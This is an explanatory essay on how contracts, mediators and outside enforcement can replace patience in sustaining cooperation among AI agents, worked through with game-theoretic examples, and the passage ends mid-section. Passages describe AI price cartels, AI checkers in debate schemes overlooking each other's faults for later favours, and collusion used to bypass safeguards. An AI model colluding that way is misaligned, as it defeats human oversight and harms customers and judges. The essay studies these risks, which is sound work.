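# Contracts, mediators and outside enforcement as substitutes for patience in AI agents

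## What patience does in repeated dealings, and what an enforcer could replace

In game theory, patience means the weight that an agent gives to later payoffs relative to immediate ones. In many bargains, each side is tempted to take the benefit without doing its part. A party that expects to deal with the other side again, and cares about those later dealings, has a reason to keep its word that a party to a one-time deal lacks. Game theorists use this idea to explain how firms, neighbours and states cooperate without a court to enforce their agreements, and how rival shops can keep prices high without agreeing to.

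Outside enforcement is the other familiar way of getting people to keep their word. An enforcer is a party outside the dealings that carries out an agreement's consequences, such as a court that awards damages or an online marketplace that withholds payment. Most human cooperation rests on some mixture of patience and outside enforcement.

An AI agent here is a software system that negotiates, buys, sells or sets prices for a person or firm, its principal. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions two early cases: the AI company Anthropic let its Claude model set prices in a small shop, and Delta Airlines announced that generative AI determines a portion of its domestic fares. The developer of such an agent has some control over how far ahead it looks. Developers could therefore build agents that weigh only the present, hoping that these agents could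 not sustain a price cartel, and rely on outside enforcers for the cooperation people do want. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what patience does in repeated dealings.

### One dilemma, played once and played daily

Suppose two agents each hold data that the other could use. Preparing the data costs an agent 1 and is worth 2 to the agent that receives it. An agent that prepares nothing and receives nothing earns 1. To prepare the data is to cooperate, to withhold it is to defect, and the payoffs (row agent first) are these:

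| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. It earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two self-interested agents that meet once will both defect and earn 1 each, though both would have earned 2 by cooperating. Game theorists call a game with this structure a social dilemma, and the two-player version is the prisoner's dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models behave in such games, uses the same four payoffs.

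Now suppose the agents meet every day, with no fixed last day. The discount factor δ (γ in machine learning papers) is the weight, from 0 to 1, that an agent gives to tomorrow's payoff relative to today's. A payoff the day after tomorrow has weight δ², and so on. An agent with δ near 1 is patient, and one with δ at or near 0 is myopic. A low δ can represent impatience or a real chance that the agents won't meet again. Tewolde and colleagues take δ as the probability that another round follows.

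The simplest way to use the future is a strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate on the first day, keep cooperating as long as nobody has defected, and after any defection defect every day for ever. If both agents follow it, each earns 2 a day, which adds up to 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ). An agent that defects today earns 3 now and 1 on every later day, which adds up to 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

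2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. At δ = 0.6, cooperation is worth 5 and defection 4.5. At δ = 0.4, cooperation is worth about 3.33 and defection about 3.67, so cooperation breaks down.

The threat is also credible. If one agent is going to defect forever, the other earns 0 in each round by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so its best reply is to carry out the punishment. Grim trigger is a subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/2, meaning that no player gains by deviating from it at any point, even after someone has already deviated.

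No strategy can sustain mutual cooperation if δ is below 1/2. An agent can always secure 1 a day by defecting, so it will give up today's extra 1 only if it expects an average of at least 1/δ a day from tomorrow on. When δ is below 1/2, that average is above 2, and the two agents cannot both average more than 2 in this game. Gentler strategies need more patience, but they keep a single mistake from ruining the relationship for good. If the agents punish a defection for only two days and then forgive it, cooperation requires δ + δ² ≥ 1, which means a δ of at least about 0.62.

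Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a prisoner's dilemma with the same jump. When the discount factor is below one half, defecting every period is the only equilibrium, and at one half many others appear. Their main result is much more general. A player's floor is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold it when it responds as well as it can; in the data example this is 1. With two sufficiently patient players, any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than its floor can be the average outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game. With three or more players, the result needs a further condition, which allows the group to reward those who carry out punishments. Results of this kind are called folk theorems because game theorists knew the basic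 one long before anybody published it.

The theorem covers more than mutual cooperation. Two patient agents could take turns exploiting each other and average about 1.5 apiece. They could also defect every day, which remains an equilibrium at every δ. Patience makes good outcomes possible without ensuring them, and the same is true of outcomes that people outside the game would rather not see.

### The same arithmetic for two sellers

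*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission's competition department, analyzes two firms that sell an identical good at the same unit cost to buyers who choose the cheaper firm. If the firms compete only once, each undercuts the other until the price falls to cost and neither makes a profit. Suppose instead that they compete every day, both charging the monopoly price and splitting a profit of, say, 100 a day. A firm that cuts its price by a cent earns almost 100 that day but nothing afterwards, because a price war follows. Keeping the monopoly price is worth 50/(1 − δ), so the firm keeps it when 50/(1 − δ) ≥ 100, which again means δ must be at least 1/2.

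The two thresholds match by coincidence, because in both games the one-day gain from cheating equals the daily loss once punishment begins (1 and 1 for the data, 50 and 50 for the sellers). In general, grim trigger works when δ is at least the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the daily loss. With n sellers that ratio is 1 − 1/n, so three sellers need a δ of at least 2/3 and ten need at least 0.9. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that at a δ of about 0.6, two firms could keep the monopoly price while three would have to sell at cost. They add that this all-or-nothing jump occurs only in this simple case, and that in richer markets more patience supports gradually higher prices.

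Real firms are far more patient than these thresholds require. A firm that can borrow at 10 per cent a year and changes its prices daily has a δ of about 0.9997 from one day to the next. In this model, impatience would not stop a hundred sellers from colluding. Something else must be stopping them, such as new firms entering the market, price cuts that rivals fail to notice, or the difficulty of settling on a price without discussing it. A pricing agent with δ near 0 would be far more impatient than any firm that can borrow from a bank.

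Economists call what these two sellers do tacit collusion. The sellers hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement, because each expects the other to react to a price cut. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that tacit collusion need not involve communication or be collusion in the legal sense. Explicit collusion, in which firms agree on prices, is the kind that antitrust law usually bans. The distinction matters for enforcement because only an explicit agreement has terms that somebody could write down and ask a third party to uphold.

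### A fine in place of the future

Return to the two agents with data, and suppose that they meet only once. Before they act, both accept a rule: whoever defects pays the other an amount t, and an enforcer watches and collects. If both defect, the two payments cancel. The table becomes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | t, 3 − t |
| **Defect** | 3 − t, t | 1, 1 |

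Against a cooperator, an agent now gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − t by defecting. Against a defector, it gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Once t exceeds 1, cooperating is better in both cases, which makes it the dominant choice. This result does not depend on δ, so the rule works even on an agent with δ of 0 that will never see its counterpart again. Such an agent would also accept the rule in the first place, since it expects 2 today with it and 1 without. If both agents cooperate, no money changes hands. The threshold is still 1 if the fine goes to the enforcer instead of the injured party.

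Tewolde and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which payment contracts support the cooperative outcome for any δ, while repetition supports it only when δ is high enough.

However, enforcers miss some defections. If the enforcer detects a defection with probability q, an agent that cares about its average earnings expects to pay q × t for defecting, and cooperation is dominant only when q × t > 1. Suppose a platform audits data deliveries and catches one defection in four. The fine then has to exceed 4, which is more than the 3 that the defector earned. An agent with no other money cannot pay that, so the platform must either hold a deposit or catch more than one defection in three, at which point a fine of 3 is enough. False accusations raise the required fine. If the platform also fines honest agents one time in twenty, deterrence depends on the difference between the two rates,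 and the fine has to exceed 1/(0.25 − 0.05) = 5.

A fine that arrives two days late also weighs only δ² × t, so an agent with δ of 0.5 is not deterred by a fine of up to 4, and an agent with δ of 0 is not deterred by a late fine of any size. A fine therefore works at any δ only if the enforcer collects it within the time the agent takes into account. A marketplace that settles accounts each evening can do this, but a court that takes a year to give judgment cannot, unless somebody with a longer view, such as the agent's principal, passes the expected loss on to the agent at once.

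### The job that a fine leaves undone

In the data example, a fine recovers the whole gain because the costs and benefits of cooperation fall on the same day. Many worthwhile actions bring their benefits later. Suppose an agent can spend 1 today cleaning up its records and will earn 3 more tomorrow as a result. The work is worth doing for any agent with δ above 1/3, but an agent with δ of 0 will never do it. An enforcer has nothing to punish here, because there is no second player and no broken promise.

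Patience has two effects in repeated dealings. It deters defection by making the loss of future cooperation matter to an agent, and it gives weight to benefits that arrive late. A fine deters defection but doesn't make an agent value late benefits more.

The gap reappears when two agents are involved. Suppose each must contribute 1 to a shared database today, and each receives 3 tomorrow if both have contributed. Patient agents would sign a contract that fines anyone who doesn't contribute. Myopic agents would refuse, because they would count the 1 they give up today and ignore the 3 they receive tomorrow. An outsider could impose the duty without their consent, but then the outsider would be the one judging that the database is worth building, and the agents would contribute only to avoid a penalty. Alternatively, a principal could pay each agent today for what the work will bring tomorrow,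 but the principal would have to be patient and have some idea what the work is worth.

### What a short horizon means for an AI agent

A developer can shorten an AI agent's horizon in at least three ways, and they are not equivalent.

One source of patience in an AI agent is the discount factor, δ, used in training. In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts an agent towards actions that earned reward, and δ sets how much credit an action gets for reward that comes later. With δ at 0, an action gets credit only for what follows immediately. Even then, the developer's choices can favour long-run behaviour. For example, a firm might train pricing agents on daily profit but keep whichever version earned most over the quarter.

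Another is the length of the episode, the stretch of experience (one conversation, one simulated market) over which training adds up reward. An agent that cares only about the current episode can still be patient inside it. If the episode has a known last round, theory predicts that cooperation unravels. Both sides defect in the last round because nothing follows it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Fudenberg and Maskin confirm that defection throughout is the only equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed end. They also say experiments suggest that people often cooperate anyway when there are many rounds. And they prove that if each player puts even a small probability on the other being irrational in the right way, a long but finite game can come close to any outcome that the folk theorem allows. Limiting an agent's concern to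 a long episode is therefore a much weaker restriction than setting δ to 0.

The last is instruction, since a firm that uses a language model can tell it which profits to care about. When Keppo and colleagues did this, pairs of agents with a long horizon in their prompts priced about 22 per cent above the competitive level, while myopic pairs priced at roughly that level. An instruction changes a model's stated goal, but the model's training may have been far from myopic.

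*Open Problems in Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021), an essay from the AI safety community, treats agents that give no weight to the future as one possible route to safe advanced AI, partly because such an agent would never do worse at its task now to make the task easier later. Short-sightedness could also discourage collusion in schemes where AI systems check each other, such as a debate between two models in front of a human judge. If the same two models meet repeatedly, each can overlook the other's faults today in return for the same favour later, which leaves the human worse off. A checker with δ of 0 gives no weight to the later favour, so the prospect of it is no reason to overlook faults now. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists the bypassing of safeguards among the dangers of collusion, and notes that systems may learn by themselves that collusion benefits them, even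 if developers don't intend it.

### The proposal as an argument with four premises

The arithmetic is the same whether or not people want the agents to cooperate. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines collusion as AI agents cooperating "in an undesired manner", which leaves open whose desires count. The forum essay *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* notes that developers already train agents to coordinate on large shared tasks. It concludes that teaching agents to coordinate only when it is welcome seems hard, because the welcome and unwelcome occasions look much alike.

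Some readers of the essay objected that collusion has a neutral definition, which is a secret agreement. The reply cited a recent case in which a large group of OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board that nobody had meant them to have. Many people called this collusion, although investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that the agents had only rarely seemed motivated to hide from humans. Tacit collusion fits the secrecy definition even less well, because sellers can do it using only the prices they post in public.

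A short horizon does not draw the distinction either. It takes away the support for both kinds of cooperation at once. The proposal is to accept that, and to have an enforcer put back only the cooperation that people want. As an argument it needs four premises:

1. People can write down the agreements that they want agents to keep, and the enforcer can verify a breach, meaning that it can observe the breach well enough to act on it.
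2. The enforcer refuses to enforce harmful agreements.
3. Without an enforcer, collusion needs patient agents.
4. Agents that would like to collude have no other way to bind themselves.

If all four premises hold, myopic agents will keep the agreements people want and will be unable to sustain the others. This conclusion applies only to deterrence. Benefits that arrive late need a separate arrangement whether or not the premises hold.

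The refusal of harmful agreements has to be assumed because fines can enforce harmful agreements as well as beneficial ones. In the example of the two sellers, undercutting gains 50 for a day, so a contract that fined undercutting by more than 50 would keep two completely myopic firms at the monopoly price for as long as someone was willing to collect the fine.

The threshold calculation shows that agents who reason out their best replies cannot hold up a price by threat of retaliation when δ is low. The claim that collusion needs patience is broader, because it holds only if impatient agents cannot reach the same outcome by any other route, including learning prices by trial and error. Xu and Hubinger describe a different kind of route, in which agents are uncertain whose action they are choosing. In the data example, suppose the two agents' choices might be swapped before they take effect.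 If the chance of a swap exceeds one in three, a purely myopic agent does better by cooperating, because its defection is too likely to be used against it.

Two colluding sellers could bind themselves without a court. They could hand their pricing to programs that both can read, or deposit money with an intermediary who doesn't ask what it is for. Either arrangement would bind them as the fine bound the agents with data.

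## Payment contracts between agents: why they work and when they fail

The fine made the two data agents cooperate, and both had agreed to it before they acted. The example did not specify who proposed the fine or how the agents divided the gain. When agents have to settle these things themselves, the outcome depends heavily on who may offer terms to whom, and it can be bad even with a reliable enforcer and a large enough fine.

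### Propose, accept, play

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) describes payment contracts for agents that learn by reinforcement. The agents play a Markov game, which moves through a series of states. In each state all agents act at once, and the state and their actions determine every agent's reward and the next state. The data example is a Markov game with a single state. A contract assigns each agent a positive or negative payment for every combination of state and actions. The payments always add up to zero, so a contract moves reward between agents without creating or destroying any.

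Before play begins, an agent chosen in advance proposes a contract, and the others accept or refuse. If all accept, the enforcer adds the payments to the agents' rewards during play. If anyone refuses, the agents play the original game with no payments.

Suppose agent A proposes to agent B that whoever withholds its data pays the other a fine of 2, and that B also pays 1 to A regardless. The fine is more than the 1 that an agent gains by withholding, so both will cooperate once the contract is in force. A then earns 2 + 1 = 3 and B earns 2 − 1 = 1. If B refuses, both defect and B also earns 1, so B loses nothing by signing.

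Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracting maximises joint welfare, meaning the sum of the agents' payoffs. This is much stronger than a folk theorem, which puts good outcomes among the many that patient agents could reach. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take the joint plan with the highest total payoff, and write a contract that fines any agent for departing from it by more than the agent could gain. Following the plan is then each agent's best choice.
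2. Add payments that the agents owe whatever they do, like B's payment of 1. These don't affect anyone's incentives, so a contract can divide the total in any proportion.
3. An agent signs if it expects at least as much as it would get by refusing. Refusing always leads back to the same original game, so each agent has a fixed price for its signature.
4. The proposer pays those prices and keeps the rest, so it earns most when the total is largest. If it proposed a contract with a smaller total, it could switch to the best plan, pay the others the same as before and keep the difference. No equilibrium can therefore contain the inferior proposal.

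B is indifferent between signing and refusing when A offers exactly 1, but in equilibrium B must sign. If B refused, A would have to offer more than 1 to get a signature, and B would also sign a slightly smaller offer that was still above 1. A would therefore have no best offer.

The argument also requires that the enforcer can tell when an agent has departed from the plan, and which agent it was. Because payments add up to zero, a contract between two agents cannot fine both. If a shared database is damaged and the enforcer doesn't know which agent did it, fining A rewards B, which may give B a reason to damage the database.

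Patience raises the fine needed to deter an agent from breaking a contract. If a single breach would bring an agent 1 extra in this step and in every later one, the breach is worth 1/(1 − δ) to it, where δ is its discount factor. That is 100 for an agent with δ of 0.99 and 1 for an agent with δ of 0. Because an agent cannot pay a fine larger than its funds, myopic agents are easier to hold to a contract once they have signed it.

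The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), states the theorem for fully observable Markov games. It adds the result that richer sets of contracts lead to higher welfare, even when the set is too limited to reach the optimum and even when agents see only part of the state. With one proposer, a designer can therefore add another type of clause without worrying that the agents will use it to make things worse.

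### What the proposer takes

The theorem's proof depends on an unequal division of the gains, and the theorem does not support an equal one. In the data example, cooperation raises the total from 2 to 4, and A takes the whole increase. The right to propose is therefore worth 2, and principals would compete for it. A platform could assign the role at random, which would give each agent 2 on average. If B never gets to propose, its principal gains nothing from contracts and has little reason to build an agent that can sign them.

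B can get a larger share by refusing low offers. If A knows that B will refuse anything below 1.5, A will offer 1.5, and the total will still be 4. Stubbornness therefore changes how the total is divided without reducing it, provided that A knows the lowest offer B will accept.

Not knowing what payment the other agent will accept does more harm. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that B could refuse A's offer and earn 1.8 with another partner, and A can't tell whether this is the case. If A offers 1.8, B is certain to sign and A keeps 2.2. If A offers 1, B signs three times in four and A keeps 3. Otherwise there is no contract and A earns 1, so A's average is 2.5. A therefore offers 1, and one time in four the deal fails even though a contract could have made both agents better off.

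Christoffersen and colleagues show that optimality can fail if every agent is allowed to propose a contract, as one might do to share the advantage of proposing. For example, suppose A and B each propose a contract that gives its proposer 3 and the other agent 1, and a contract takes effect only if both sign it. If each signs only its own, neither contract takes effect and both earn 1. Neither can do better by signing the other's contract, since that would also leave it with 1.

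### When agents can make binding offers without consent

Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people whose actions affect one another will agree on contracts that lead to an efficient outcome. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, tested this idea in a game with two stages. In the first stage, all players simultaneously announce binding promises of the form "if we end up taking these actions, I will pay you this much". In the second, they play the game with the promised payments added. Promises take effect without anyone having to accept them. Everyone knows the payoffs, contracts are free and the enforcer never fails.

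Coase's conclusion holds when only one side's actions affect the other. In his example of a steel mill whose output harms a laundry, the laundry can pay the mill to produce the amount that is best for the two together. Such payments may not work when each side's actions affect the other.

Jackson and Wilkie's main example is a public good, something that benefits both players whoever pays for it. Contributing a unit costs a player 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each earns 4 + 3 − 5 = 2:

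| | B contributes | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **A abstains** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Abstaining is better for each player whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. One remedy is for each player to promise to pay the other 2 for contributing. If one player contributes, the other gains exactly 2 by abstaining but forfeits the promised payment of 2. Neither player then does better by abstaining, so both contributing becomes an equilibrium.

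However, neither player would want to make that promise if it expected the other to make it. Suppose B promises A 2 for contributing. Instead of returning the favour, A can promise B 1.1 for every unit that either of them contributes, including A's own. The payoffs become:

| | B contributes | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **A abstains** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

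A's promise to pay B if A itself contributes cancels more than half of what B offered, so A now prefers to abstain whatever B does. A's promise to pay for B's contribution more than covers the 1 that B would lose by contributing alone, so B contributes. A earns 2.9 instead of 2, B earns only 0.1, and the total falls from 4 to 3.

Jackson and Wilkie turn this into a test based on each player's solo payoff, the most it could secure if it alone could make promises. In the public good example this is 3, because A can abstain and pay B just over 1 to contribute. B cannot prevent this, since A can cancel any promise from B by promising the same amount back, and then add its own promise on top. Any equilibrium in which the players make definite promises must therefore give each of them at least its solo payoff. The two solo payoffs add up to 6, but the players can earn at most 4 together, so this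 game has no such equilibrium. In the equilibria that do exist, the players randomise over their promises, and the outcome is inefficient.

Some prisoner's dilemmas pass the test. Cooperation becomes possible when Jackson and Wilkie change the payoffs to 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when one player exploits the other. The data example also passes. An agent there can withhold its own data and pay its counterpart 1 to cooperate, but this leaves it with 3 − 1 = 2, no more than it gets from mutual cooperation. An agent's data is worth 2 to the other agent whether or not the other shares its own. The public good example fails because the second unit is worth less than the first, so an agent gains by buying the other's contribution and saving its own.

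Binding promises can also worsen the outcome of games that needed no contract. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In the best outcome, which is already an equilibrium, A swerves and B drives straight, giving A 1 and B 2. But A can promise to pay B 20 if that outcome occurs. Swerving while B drives straight would then leave A with −19, so A will certainly drive straight and B has to swerve, which gives A 2 and B nothing. A makes the promise to rule out the original outcome, so A never has to pay.

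### Two cartels, one of which works

Jackson and Wilkie apply their test to competing firms. The efficient outcome for the firms is the cartel outcome, which leaves customers worse off. The result depends on how the firms compete.

The two sellers who share a monopoly profit of 100 a day can sustain their cartel with payment contracts if they compete on price. Each promises to pay the other 50 if it undercuts while the other keeps the monopoly price. A seller that undercuts then takes nearly 100, pays 50 and ends up with slightly less than it had before. Jackson and Wilkie show that neither seller can do better by making a different promise. Like a fine on undercutting, the arrangement works even when δ is 0. It also involves no joint contract that an enforcer could recognise as a cartel agreement, because each seller makes a separate public promise to pay for cutting its price, something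 customers like. Colluders can use such conditional commitments to sustain many other outcomes.

If the firms compete on quantity, the cartel breaks down. Suppose production costs nothing and the price equals 30 minus total output. Two firms competing in the ordinary way each produce 10 units and earn 100. A cartel would produce 15 units in all and earn 225. But one firm can produce 18 units by itself, sell them at a price of 12 for 216, and pay the other firm 36 to stay out of the market, which is the most the other could have earned by entering. The first firm keeps 180, and the second could use the same strategy against the first. The two solo payoffs add up to at least 360, so a cartel earning 225 can't give both firms as much as they could get alone. Jackson and Wilkie point out that the failure is good for society in this case.

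With two players, A can cancel B's promise by promising the money back, but a third player makes this more expensive. Suppose B promises a large sum to each of the other two if B takes a certain action. To undo this threat, A has to pay B twice that sum and receives it only once, so B's commitment holds. Jackson and Wilkie show that three or more players can support any outcome that leaves each of them at least as well off as some equilibrium of the original game. That includes the public good and the quantity cartel. A third seller therefore makes collusion harder when sellers rely on patience, but can remove the obstacle that stopped two sellers when they can make binding promises.

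Two players who cannot trust each other's promises can bring in a third player with no stake in the market, who only holds their deposits and returns them if both keep to the plan. Jackson and Wilkie caution that if all players but one can coordinate their promises, they can again undo anything the remaining player commits to.

### Ways to repair the bargaining

A larger menu of contracts raises welfare when there is one proposer, but it can prevent efficient outcomes when players can freely make unilateral promises. Several earlier papers had found that promises to match other people's contributions lead to efficient provision of public goods. Jackson and Wilkie explain that this result depended on limiting what players could promise. If a player may also promise to pay for its own contribution, the efficient outcome can break down.

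The contracting game of Christoffersen and colleagues avoids this trouble because terms take effect only with everyone's consent and nobody can add another promise after signing. Jackson and Wilkie observe that after a contract is signed, a party may still gain from a unilateral offer that undoes part of it, and that a clause excluding all other contracts between the parties would help. A platform that enforces contracts between AI agents would have to honour such clauses, but it could do nothing about promises the agents make through another enforcer.

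If the agents can't make a contract exclusive, they can choose one that nobody wants to undo. Jackson and Wilkie do this by pooling the payoffs and splitting the total evenly after every outcome. In the public good example, each player would get 2 if both contribute, 1.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. Both players then want the largest total, and neither gains by manipulating the other.

Taking turns is not enough by itself. Jackson and Wilkie argue that as long as each player can respond to the others' promises, every player can still secure at least its solo payoff, and the inefficiency remains. If some players cannot respond, the advantage shifts to whoever moves first or last. If each round of offers takes time or effort, bargaining uses up part of the gain. Alternating offers work better when an offer binds nobody until the other side accepts it, but the improvement then comes from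 requiring acceptance rather than from taking turns.

Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, finds that a right to refuse payments is not enough by itself. Before acting, players announce together what they promise to pay and what payments they will accept. In Yamada's first version, what a player accepts can depend on the actions taken but not on what the other player has promised. This version fails in the same public good example. Suppose both players plan to contribute and A's share is no more than 2. A will contribute only if it would have to pay B for abstaining while B contributes, so B must have announced that it accepts money in that case. A can exploit this by refusing all of B's money and promising B only 1.5 in that case. A then abstains and keeps 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, while B contributes and gets 0.5.

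The fix is to let acceptance depend on what the other side has promised. B announces that it will accept A's payments only if A has promised exactly what the plan requires. If A changes its promises, B refuses its payments and both players abstain. Yamada shows that with two players, this can support any efficient outcome that gives each of them at least what it would get in some equilibrium of the original game in which players don't randomise. If payments also lapse whenever anyone refuses, the result extends to any number of players. It then holds even when no player may promise more than it earns, provided that nobody ends up with a negative payoff. Jackson and Wilkie set no such limit, but an agent with a small deposit could not make A's promise of 20 in Chicken.

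Geffner and colleagues consider a rule close to Yamada's, a final vote in which any player can cancel all promises and return to the original game. They show that it works but regard it as unrealistic because it lets players nullify one another's binding contracts. They instead propose that players make promises in small steps, adding no more than a fixed cap in each round. Players continue to another round only if everyone votes to go on. Otherwise they play the game with the promises made so far.

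They illustrate it with a game in which both players choose option 1 or option 2. If both choose option 1, they get nothing. If both choose option 2, A gets 10 and B loses 3. If they choose differently, each loses 2. Both choosing option 2 gives the highest total, 7, but B won't agree to it without compensation. With one round of unlimited promises, A would promise B just 1, which is enough to make option 2 a best reply for B. B would then end up with −2, worse off than without any promises.

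With a cap of 1 per round, A promises 1 in each of six rounds, to be paid if both choose option 2. B then gets 3 and A keeps 4. If anyone departs from the schedule, both stop and choose option 1. This threat remains credible because a player who switches from option 1 while the other stays loses 2, and one round of promises can change that by at most 1. Geffner and colleagues compare the procedure to disarmament, where states reduce their arsenals in steps small enough that no state becomes vulnerable.

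Their theorem covers any finite game with an equilibrium that survives small changes to the payoffs. From that equilibrium, the procedure can reach every division of the maximum total that leaves each player strictly better off, as long as the cap is small enough. In one of their examples, the equilibrium gives each player 5 but does not survive small payoff changes, so A can destroy it with a single small promise. A then gets at least 9 and B gets 2.

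Yamada shows that an efficient equilibrium exists, as do Geffner and colleagues, but neither paper shows that every equilibrium is efficient. Christoffersen and colleagues prove this stronger result, but only for a game with a single proposer. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default division, such as equal shares, to help players settle on one of the efficient equilibria. They add that any bad equilibria their procedure introduces cannot be much worse than the original ones, because any player can stop after the first capped round.

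### Signing a contract takes some foresight

The agents discussed so far care, when they sign a contract, about what it will bring them later, but very short-sighted agents might not. The definitions that Christoffersen and colleagues use imply two limits on their theorem, though these limits are inferred from the definitions and are not results in their paper.

Play begins one step after signing, so at the signing stage an agent discounts all later payoffs by δ. B signs if δ times its payoff with the contract is at least δ times its payoff without it. As long as δ is above 0, it cancels out and the proof can ignore it. When δ is 0, both sides of the inequality equal 0, so B is indifferent to every contract, and A is indifferent between proposing a good one, a bad one or none. Any choice at the signing stage, including refusal, is then consistent with equilibrium, and the theorem no longer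 guarantees anything.

If signing a contract lowers an agent's immediate reward, the agent may refuse even when δ is above 0. Suppose checking the contract takes computing time that reduces an agent's reward by 0.1, and the data agents split the gain equally, so that each expects to gain 1 from the contract. Each agent signs only if δ × 1 ≥ 0.1. If A tries to take the whole gain, B will refuse at any δ, because it would lose 0.1 and gain nothing. Even if checking took no computing time, reinforcement training with δ at 0 would not teach an agent to sign a good contract, because the reward in the signing step would be the same whether it signed or refused.

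Gradual procedures require more patience. If each round of capped promises took a day, an agent that could earn 1 by stopping now would wait k days for a payoff of 2 only if 2δᵏ ≥ 1. The longest it would wait is six days if δ is 0.9 and one day if δ is 0.5.

The myopic agent in the earlier example accepted its fine because signing, delivery and settlement all happened on the same day, which it treated as the present. Other exchanges can work the same way if a platform completes them within a single step. When that isn't possible, somebody with a longer horizon has to accept the terms on the agent's behalf.

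The other limit is that the agents would sign the contract that is best by their own standards, which may look terrible to anyone else. The theorem defines joint welfare as the discounted sum of the agents' rewards, using the agents' own discount factor δ, and the contract they would sign maximises that sum.

For example, suppose two agents share an apple orchard. If they pick carefully, they get 4 baskets in total every season, indefinitely. If they strip the trees, they get 10 baskets this season and the trees die. Without rules, stripping becomes a scramble that crushes 2 of the 10 baskets, leaving each agent with 4. Careful picking is worth 4/(1 − δ) baskets to the two agents together, which exceeds 10 only if the discount factor δ is above 0.6.

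If the agents have a δ of 0.3, careful picking is worth about 5.7 to them and stripping is worth 10. The theorem predicts that they will sign a contract that fines anyone who grabs fruit out of turn. They will then strip the trees in an orderly way, taking 10 baskets instead of 8, and leave a dead orchard. The contract resolves the conflict between the two agents, but it does not protect next year's harvest because neither agent gives next year enough weight.

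Owners with a δ of 0.95 would value careful picking at 80 baskets and stripping the trees at 10. If the owners wrote the contract and had the enforcer fine agents for careless picking on the day it happened, even agents with a δ of 0 would leave the trees alive.

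## Mediators and platform rules

A payment contract changes what agents earn from the actions they choose, while a mediator makes no payments but can choose actions for agents that let it. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006), in *Strong Mediated Equilibrium*, define a mediator as a reliable party that can ask agents for the right to play on their behalf and then acts in a way it has specified beforehand. Agents can decline and play the game directly.

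### Delegating in the data example

Suppose a platform offers the two data agents this plan. If both delegate, the platform shares both agents' data. If only one delegates, the platform withholds that agent's data. The original table gains a third choice:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
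| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating and defecting both earn 3 against an agent that cooperates by itself and 1 against an agent that defects. Against an agent that delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. Delegating also earns more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does. An agent therefore never does worse by delegating, and if both delegate, neither can gain by switching. All these payoffs arrive on the same day, so two agents with δ of 0 that will never meet again can still cooperate this way. They need no deposit because nobody pays a fine.

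If A is certain that B will defect, however, A earns 1 whether it delegates or defects. Tewolde and colleagues point out that mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium. A fine above 1 removes that equilibrium. With the mediator, A strictly prefers to delegate if it sees any chance that B will too, but a fee can change this. If the platform charges 0.1 per use, A delegates only if it thinks the chance that B will delegate is above one in ten. A platform can avoid this problem by charging only when both agents delegate, and it could then charge almost 1.

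The construction works in many other games. For any outcome that gives every player more than some equilibrium of the original game, the mediator plays that outcome if everyone delegates, and otherwise plays the delegators' parts in the equilibrium. An agent that refuses to delegate then faces opponents who are playing the equilibrium, so it can earn no more than its equilibrium payoff. Tewolde and colleagues prove that this supports the better outcome without any condition on δ. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, cite a stronger result by Monderer and Tennenholtz that in symmetric games, where all players have the same options and payoffs, some mediator can always make the outcome with the highest total payoff an equilibrium.

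Contracts can reach some outcomes that mediators can't. In the game that Geffner and colleagues used to illustrate capped promises, A gains 10 and B loses 3 if both choose option 2. B's highest possible payoff is 0, which B gets if both choose option 1. A mediator therefore can't give B a reason to choose option 2, but A can do so by paying B.

### Larger groups

Mediation becomes fragile as the number of agents grows. Tewolde and colleagues use a public goods game in which three agents start with 1 unit each, and every unit contributed returns half a unit to each of them. If everyone contributes, each earns 1.5. If nobody does, each earns 1. If two contribute, they earn 1 each and the third earns 2.

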